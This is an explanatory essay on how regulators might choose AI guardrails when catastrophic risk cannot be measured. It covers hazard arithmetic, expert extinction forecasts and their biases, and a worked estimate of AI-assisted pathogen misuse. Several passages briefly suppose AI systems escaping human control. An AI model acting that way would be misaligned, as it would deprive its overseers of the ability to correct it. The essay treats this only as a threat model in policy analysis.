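# Choosing guardrails for AI when the size of the risk is unknown

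## The decision and what is unknown about it

An AI guardrail is any measure, binding or voluntary, that limits how people build, release or use artificial intelligence. The mildest guardrails only require a company to disclose what it has tested. Stricter ones restrict who may use a system, and the strictest halt its development. Governments and companies have to choose among them now, although nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm advanced AI will do.

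The choice is hardest where the possible harm is very large or irreversible. The chance of such harm, for example a biological attack that kills millions, is called catastrophic risk. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Losing control of AI systems could lead to either kind of harm, or to neither if people regained control. These harms have different probabilities, so readers need to know which harm an estimate covers to interpret it.

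### A regulator in December 2026

Suppose a company has trained a model much stronger than anything on the market and wants to release it in January. A regulator's testers report that the model is far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and works for long stretches without supervision. They saw no catastrophe in the tests, but they cannot rule one out and decline to estimate its probability. The regulator can allow the release, delay it by three months, or allow it with conditions, such as restricting access to approved customers. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagined a similar case in which scientists tell an agency head that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, but that they cannot say precisely how likely this is.

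In the summer of 2026 the US government gave versions of all three answers in under four weeks. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two new models from the AI company Anthropic, which took them offline. Two weeks later the government let Mythos return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for approved customers only, at the government's request. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI announced a general release in July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

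Sources disagree about whether anyone gave permission. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order disclaims any mandatory licence, and a White House official told Axios that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies." The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* replies that if the government punishes companies that do not comply, a scheme is voluntary in name only.

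A regulator in December has little to rely on. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June block was based on neither formal testing nor an agreed threshold of danger. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered. Some help is coming. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the leading developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

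### Four unknowns

The regulator lacks four pieces of information, although people often speak of "the risk" of a model as if one number would settle the decision.

One unknown is which harms are possible. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into misuse by people, malfunctions (including loss of control), and systemic effects such as mass job displacement. These categories help, but testers can only test for harms that somebody has thought of. The benchmark that Trump ordered in June measures cyber ability, so a model could pass it and still help someone make a pathogen. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) calls some AI harms "unknown unknowns" because neither the harm nor its probability can be known.

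**How likely they are.** There is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. People who offer odds also often mean different things by "doom". Some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has given such an estimate, calls doing so "just making a wild guess." The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, but Fry objects that these labels presuppose a probability that nobody has shown how to calculate.

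The severity of different AI harms is hard to compare. Deaths can be counted, but it is much less clear how to weigh a week without hospital computers against a lasting loss of human control over government. Fry, following the regulation scholar Julia Black, gives the example of biodiversity loss and poverty, which are both plainly bad but can't be ranked on a common scale. Even familiar dangers leave room for judgement. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom scored risks very differently under the same European food-safety rules.

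One unknown is how much a given guardrail would help. Limiting a model to approved customers keeps strangers from misusing it, but does little if the model escapes control on an approved customer's own computers. Fry points out that regulators need to establish a causal link between what they govern and the harm they fear, and that they often haven't had time to do so for new AI systems.

A short formula shows how the last three unknowns combine. For a single listed harm,

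benefit of the guardrail = *p* × *r* × *L*

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the guardrail, *r* is the fraction of that probability which the guardrail removes, and *L* is the size of the loss. Take a mass-death event with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent, and a guardrail that removes between 5 and 50 percent of it. The guardrail then cuts the probability by anything from 0.005 to 0.5 percentage points, a hundredfold range. If the loss is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the range becomes a thousandfold. And *r* matters exactly as much as *p*, since halving either one halves the benefit. It can even be negative, if a restriction drives people to a more dangerous product. Harms that nobody has listed do not enter the formula at all.

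### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of why some of these numbers are missing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. An insurer does not know whose house will burn down, but it knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, so it can charge for the danger and spread the cost among its customers. Uncertainty arises when there are too few similar cases to estimate such a rate, generally because the situation is nearly unique. The release of a model stronger than any before it looks like a clear case of uncertainty.

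Milton Friedman, in a passage quoted by Mises Wire, considered the distinction invalid, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Ludwig von Mises, by contrast, thought it meaningless to apply the calculus of probability to a single event, such as the 1944 presidential election.

Knight wrote that for a single decision taken on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person forms an estimate anyway and treats it like any other probability. But sensible people rarely take a decision wholly on its own, and over a lifetime of choices their errors partly cancel. Knight allowed one exception, a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. This exception matters for catastrophic AI risk because there may be no later decisions over which to average out a mistake.

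A regulator's estimate of a probability does not necessarily deserve much trust, though Friedman may well be right that a regulator can always produce one. One official writes 1 percent and another writes 10, and there is no record of past cases to correct either. When informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of outcomes, they face deep uncertainty. The regulator faces both deep uncertainty and risk in Knight's sense, which can be measured as a frequency. Testers can run a model ten thousand times and count how often it obeys a forbidden request, but they cannot count how often such a slip would grow into a disaster outside the laboratory.

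Some commentators conclude that governments should leave unquantifiable dangers alone. Tokson answers that governments already act on dangers they can only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. But he concedes that regulation would be unjustified if it impeded benefits that, though also uncertain, probably outweighed the harms. That seems right, and it means that uncertainty alone is no argument for or against regulation. The precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection, therefore needs a further argument.

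### How small hazards add up

A probability also needs a period of time. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is *h* per month and stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* months is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If the hazard of a mass-death event is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through twelve months without one is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The chance of catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard counts only if the earlier months passed safely. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates for any actual model.

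| Hazard per month | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 45.3% | 70.1% |

A monthly risk that sounds negligible can thus be intolerable over a decade. Getting through the first year without a catastrophe is also weak reassurance, because the chance of doing so is about 89 percent even when the risk is 1 percent a month.

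Real hazards change over time. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a month and halves every year as developers learn from experience, the total chance of catastrophe levels off at about 21 percent, however long the model stays in use. If it starts at 0.1 percent a month and doubles every year as models grow stronger, the chance over five years is 31 percent, compared with 6 percent if it had stayed at 0.1 percent.

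By the same arithmetic, the three-month delay offers little protection unless people use it to reduce the hazard. Suppose the whole hazard comes from the new model and begins at its release, at 1 percent a month. The delay alone cuts exposure over the next ten years from 120 months to 117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 70 to 69 percent. If the developer also uses the three months to halve the hazard, the chance falls to 44 percent.

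### Two errors

A regulator can impose an unnecessary guardrail or omit a necessary one. An unnecessary guardrail deprives users of the model's help for three months, and some may not wait. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Chinese models are now so close in quality, and so much cheaper, that every unpredictable pause in access to US models risks pushing developers and governments towards them. Customers who have rebuilt their systems around a rival may not return in April.

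The regulator can usually lift a needless guardrail and recover much of what was lost. It can also add a missing guardrail later if the harm is reversible. If criminals use the model to knock out a bank's computers for a week, the bank restores them, and the regulator learns from the attack and sets new conditions. After an extinction or a permanent loss of human control, nobody could add the guardrail. The two errors are therefore unequal, and a regulator might reasonably accept several needless delays to avoid one omission that leads to irreversible harm.

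Irreversibility makes leaving out a needed guardrail a more serious error, but it doesn't settle how many guardrails to adopt, because a remote enough danger can still matter less than a large and certain harm. Some harms of delay are irreversible too, since a patient who dies before a treatment arrives does not benefit from its later approval. The outcome also doesn't reliably show which error, if any, the regulator made. If the regulator delays a model and nothing happens, the guardrail may have worked or been pointless.

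### Why benefit and danger rise together

The same AI model is often both helpful and dangerous. Someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can repair it or use it to break in, and a model that finds more flaws makes both easier. Trump's June order reflects this. In it, he told agencies to build a classified test of cyber ability to identify the models that need scrutiny. He also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including those same models where appropriate. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack.

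Greater ability is not, by itself, a reason to release a model or to withhold it. Suppose it doubles both the gain if all goes well and the loss if it does not. The stakes double, but the threshold probability of disaster, above which release is not worthwhile, stays the same. If the loss grows faster than the gain, that threshold falls, and the regulator should tolerate less risk than before.

The benefits and dangers of a model can be partly separated, and a good guardrail takes advantage of this. Giving Mythos to cyber defenders first was an attempt to gain the benefits while limiting the danger. This may work for software flaws, which defenders can repair before attackers find them. It offers less protection against a model that escapes its users' control, because the users' good intentions no longer determine what the model does.

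### Four attitudes, one order of work

People who agree on all of this still want different policies. Some would halt AI development until developers show that it is safe. Others would slow down and test, so that abilities do not grow faster than the means of checking them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill that would let a regulator require limits on how fast abilities grow. A third group would judge each model case by case, much as the US government did with GPT-5.6. A fourth would release models and correct problems as they appear. The US vice president came close to this view in September, stating a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

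Deploying AI and adapting as problems appear depends on mistakes becoming apparent early and staying small enough to undo, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will. Halting relies on the hope that somebody can eventually demonstrate safety, since otherwise the halt would never end.

The regulator's questions come in much the same order, whatever attitude it starts from. It has to estimate the risk, from expert forecasts and then from scenarios, tests and incidents, and the benefits that delay or restriction would give up. Comparing the two is fairly simple if the estimated probability is right. Because that estimate may be badly wrong, the regulator also needs a rule for acting when no probability can be trusted, and has to judge whether waiting would bring better evidence. It then chooses a guardrail and the level at which the guardrail takes effect, and finally looks for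 ways that rivals, evasion, industry capture or obsolescence could defeat it.

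## Expert forecasts of the risk and how far to trust them

The quickest way to estimate the risk from advanced AI is to ask people who study it. Many of them answer with their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. These numbers reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the warning became far more explosive once it was publicly backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, but called the risk from present models low, as Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports. The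 worry was that superintelligence, AI far more able than any person, could emerge once AI systems can improve themselves.

Individual experts' estimates of the chance of AI doom span almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Surveys improve on these individual estimates by putting the same question to many people, including some whom journalists would not have interviewed.

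### The main forecasts

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, because some respondents gave very high figures. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

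A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent for AI experts and 2.13 percent for superforecasters.

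People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

The most recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, included no question on extinction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine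 in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI comes, the median expert expects it in 2050.

The ninth round, which closed on June 10, did include questions about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), if AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08 percent chance by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Since the panel's median date for general intelligence is 2050, most of its experts would presumably put the unconditional risk by 2100 well below 10 percent.

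| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Summit attendees | Feb. 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
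| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | The same | 10% |

Some of these forecasts are old. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since the 2023 survey. In that survey, about 35 percent of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't establish a trend, and neither result is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

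### Who answers

The 25 percent median is much more informative about what leaders in AI safety believe than about what AI experts in general believe, because people who think AI poses a negligible danger rarely make a career of reducing it or attend a summit on the subject. One critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos on those ideas to read. The organisers accepted the point about selection but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed.

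*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even starker case. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as in the 2023 survey, and their median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the AI researchers' figure. Selection probably accounts for much of the gap. But the Harvard version also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to tick instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey.

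Selection also affected the 2022 tournament. About 42 percent of its experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom are concerned about AI.

Critics suspect something similar of the 2023 survey, since only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part. One researcher who ignored the invitation suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that most respondents received $50, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence in the survey's favour is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so safety enthusiasts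 did not produce the headline figure. Some other bias could still have affected it, perhaps lowering it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Reading more might not raise their estimates of the risk, since people who find the arguments for AI risk weak may also be less inclined to study them.

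### The question, the deadline and the meaning of doom

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents slightly different questions. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, while another gave 10 percent for the same outcome arising because humans could not control AI. These answers are hard to reconcile, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. Since the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

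The format of the answer can matter far more. In a separate study, the tournament's organisers asked the general public for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, and the median answer was 5 percent. When they first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Nobody knows how strongly experts would react to the same change. AI Impacts argues that people who really mean one in a million but feel obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair defence of the experts' 5 percent median, but experts might still answer differently after comparing AI with lightning.

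A survey that asked an open question got different results. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4 percent concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The University College London team considers these results a corrective to the focus on long-term dangers, and objects that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion.

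The finding is compatible with a median of 5 percent for extinction, because a researcher can give extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question measures what comes to mind first, and a regulator can't convert that into a probability. The survey also had a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4 percent of the people they invited.

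Different deadlines also make forecasts hard to compare. Hubinger's 10 percent covers ten years, while the tournament experts' 3 percent covers about 78. At a constant hazard rate, they amount to roughly 1 percent and 0.04 percent a year, a gap of about 27-fold instead of threefold. Deadlines are easy to misreport. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticised Hubinger's number but described it as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which would more than double the yearly hazard.

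The definition of doom may affect forecasts more than anything else. On the institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who had been far less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, gave 70 percent. They evidently think AI can do serious harm but doubt that its accidents and attacks will become catastrophes.

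Researchers at MIT used a threshold between these. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.08 and 1 percent. But in the MIT study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after finding that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their colleagues.

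Disempowerment is even vaguer, and the same median includes answers from two attendees of the February summit who described it differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent human disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. The other would not count the future as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

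### Why months of debate changed few minds

The tournament's organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. They put participants in teams, asked them to write out their reasoning and paid them for persuading others. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 couldn't be scored in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants had changed their minds by the end, even among the most active.

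Some of this was due to the format. Participants recalled that the debate was spread over 59 questions, that feedback on their reasoning often took more than a week, and that many notes looked hasty. Half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One superforecaster said that discussion became much less useful after a couple of weeks, and that many colleagues assumed recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Some answers were careless. One participant remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent.

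A better format would probably not have closed the gap. The participants who worried most and least about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators, so they made few conflicting predictions that could prove either side wrong within a few years. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This suggests that the participants disagreed about how fragile the world is in general, which arguments about AI alone were unlikely to change.

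The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. This time the organisers defined existential catastrophe tightly, as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, such as the population staying below one million for a million years. Even so, many of the disagreements came down to differences in worldview that extend well beyond AI.

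### What the resolved questions reveal

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Those 38 questions covered topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute scored everyone's forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. The newer panel may also be underestimating progress. In the spring of 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year an AI model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks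 that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before the forecasting round closed.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, since both also made mistakes elsewhere, for instance by expecting too much of green hydrogen. The results therefore don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Individually, neither group's forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute also found a correlation close to zero between participants' accuracy over the first three years and their estimates of risk over the next eighty.

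The underestimates still bear on the risk indirectly. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent, when they assumed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070. The panel's experts raised their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 fivefold when they assumed rapid progress. If progress is faster than forecasters assumed, their own reasoning implies that their overall estimates should rise, although the 38 questions cannot show whether that reasoning is correct.

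Encouragingly, the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast. Taking the median helps when people's errors point in different directions and cancel out. It does not correct an error that everyone shares, and there has been no outcome that could reveal such an error in forecasts of extinction.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, but that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

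Knight's insurer could rely on a record of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. More data on today's systems would not necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current technology.

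Forecasters can sometimes use a tested theory to estimate a risk when there are no past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can calculate the odds of a large one. Asteroids follow physical laws, but nobody has a comparable model of the inventions and political decisions that will shape AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' written reasoning and found mostly the kind of speculation ordinary people engage in.

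That leaves the forecaster's record, but they offer a mathematical argument that it reveals little about how well someone judges very small risks. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second knows them too but never gives a probability below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Their forecasts differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up 1 percent of all events if probabilities are evenly spread. Even on those events, their scores differ only slightly.

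Here ε is the 1 percent floor. A common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, the gap between the two forecasters' average scores is of the order of ε². Chance variation in an average over *N* events shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so detecting the gap takes of the order of 1/ε⁴ events, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the gap is of the order of ε³, and the number of events needed rises to the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

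These totals assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the chance variation cancels, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell the two forecasters apart. The conclusion still holds, because that is far more than the 38 questions the tournament has resolved.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overestimates a rare danger is penalized very little. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those aside. They think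 a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to those who disagree, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants the restriction.

Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks developers should have to show their products are safe, as makers of medicines do, could accept all the points about reference classes and scoring and still draw the opposite conclusion.

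### Replies

Some critics of the essay defend the idea that any event can have a probability. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. But they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular estimates lack the evidence a public decision requires.

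A stronger reply is that governments cannot avoid guessing, because policy decisions are already, as AI Impacts puts it, big bets on guesses about the future. A regulator who allows or blocks a release implicitly judges whether the danger is small enough to accept, even without writing down a number. Writing one down at least lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities make it possible to track who consistently predicts AI progress well. This works for AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider worth forecasting, but forecasts of extinction face the scoring problem they describe.

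A reader commented beneath the essay that its argument also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about probabilities without a reference class.

The two sides disagree less about practice than about principle. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked why such policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Together, these demands amount to testing each guardrail at both ends of the range, which requires no precise estimate.

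Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody should enter 3 percent into a calculation as if it were an accident rate. They go too far in saying that policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses, because such surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, even if they are weak evidence of what will happen. Before these surveys, people could claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. But in the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others.

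### Using the forecasts in a decision

A regulator using forecasts should first define the event being forecast, including its deadline and the harm it covers. The forecasts above concern all AI over years or decades, so none of them is an estimate of the danger from a single model release. To estimate that danger, the regulator has to use scenarios and tests.

The statement should also include what the forecasters assumed about future guardrails. Some members of the institute's panel gave low numbers because they expected early disasters to lead to protective rules. These numbers don't prove that rules are unnecessary, because the forecasters assumed such rules would be adopted. The benefit formula requires the probability *without* the guardrail. MIT's researchers explicitly asked their experts to make this distinction. The experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would reduce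 the severity of AI harms but still leave each of the 24 risks with more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030.

The regulator should record next to each number who gave it, how the organisers recruited them, how many people declined and what form their answers took. Otherwise, the summit's 25 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent look like two measurements of the same thing.

The regulator should then keep the range of forecasts rather than reduce it to one number. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. If a policy were worthwhile only if the risk were above 10 percent, the choice between the median and the mean would decide whether to adopt it, although that choice has nothing to do with AI. Averaging the experts' forecasts with the superforecasters' would be worse, because it would produce a number that few people in either group believe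 and hide a disagreement the regulator needs to know about.

Finally, the regulator can test whether the decision changes across the range of forecasts. Suppose a government is choosing between no new rules, mandatory safety tests and a halt to frontier development. It considers the tests justified if AI has more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and a halt justified above 5 percent (both thresholds are invented for this example). The tournament's median forecast was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. Despite the eightfold difference, either figure would justify the tests but not a halt. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, which would justify a halt. At least a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, which might not justify even the tests. The government could therefore adopt the tests without deciding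 which group's median to trust, but the case for a halt would depend on whether the most worried quarter of the experts is right.

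## Building an estimate from scenarios, tests and incidents

A single number for the chance of an AI catastrophe is hard to check and even harder to apply to one model. An analyst can instead split a harm into the steps that lead to it, estimate each step and multiply the estimates.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. The researchers chose nine scenarios with four security experts. For each scenario, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often an attack succeeds and how much harm a successful attack does. They first estimate these factors for a world in which attackers hardly use AI, for which past cases and threat reports provide some data, and then estimate how much AI changes each one. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for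 each factor from its likely range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of totals.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know the chance that, within one year, someone uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen that kills more than a million people. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts in a year | 1 | 10 |
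| Share of attempts in which the model gives help the group could not do without | 3% | 30% |
| Chance that a group with this help makes a working pathogen | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that its release kills more than a million people | 1% | 10% |
| **Chance of the harm within the year** | **1 in 3.3 million** | **1 in 330** |

Each of the four steps is uncertain by a factor of ten, which would be quite precise for questions like these. These factors multiply, so the highest estimate is ten thousand times the lowest.

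All four figures are unlikely to lie at the same end of their ranges. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure of each range, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A Monte Carlo simulation would then give a 90 percent range for the total of about 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 3,300, only a hundredfold. But the errors may well not be independent. If the model is more capable than the analyst believes, the second and third figures are probably both too low. If all four errors move together, the range is ten thousandfold again.

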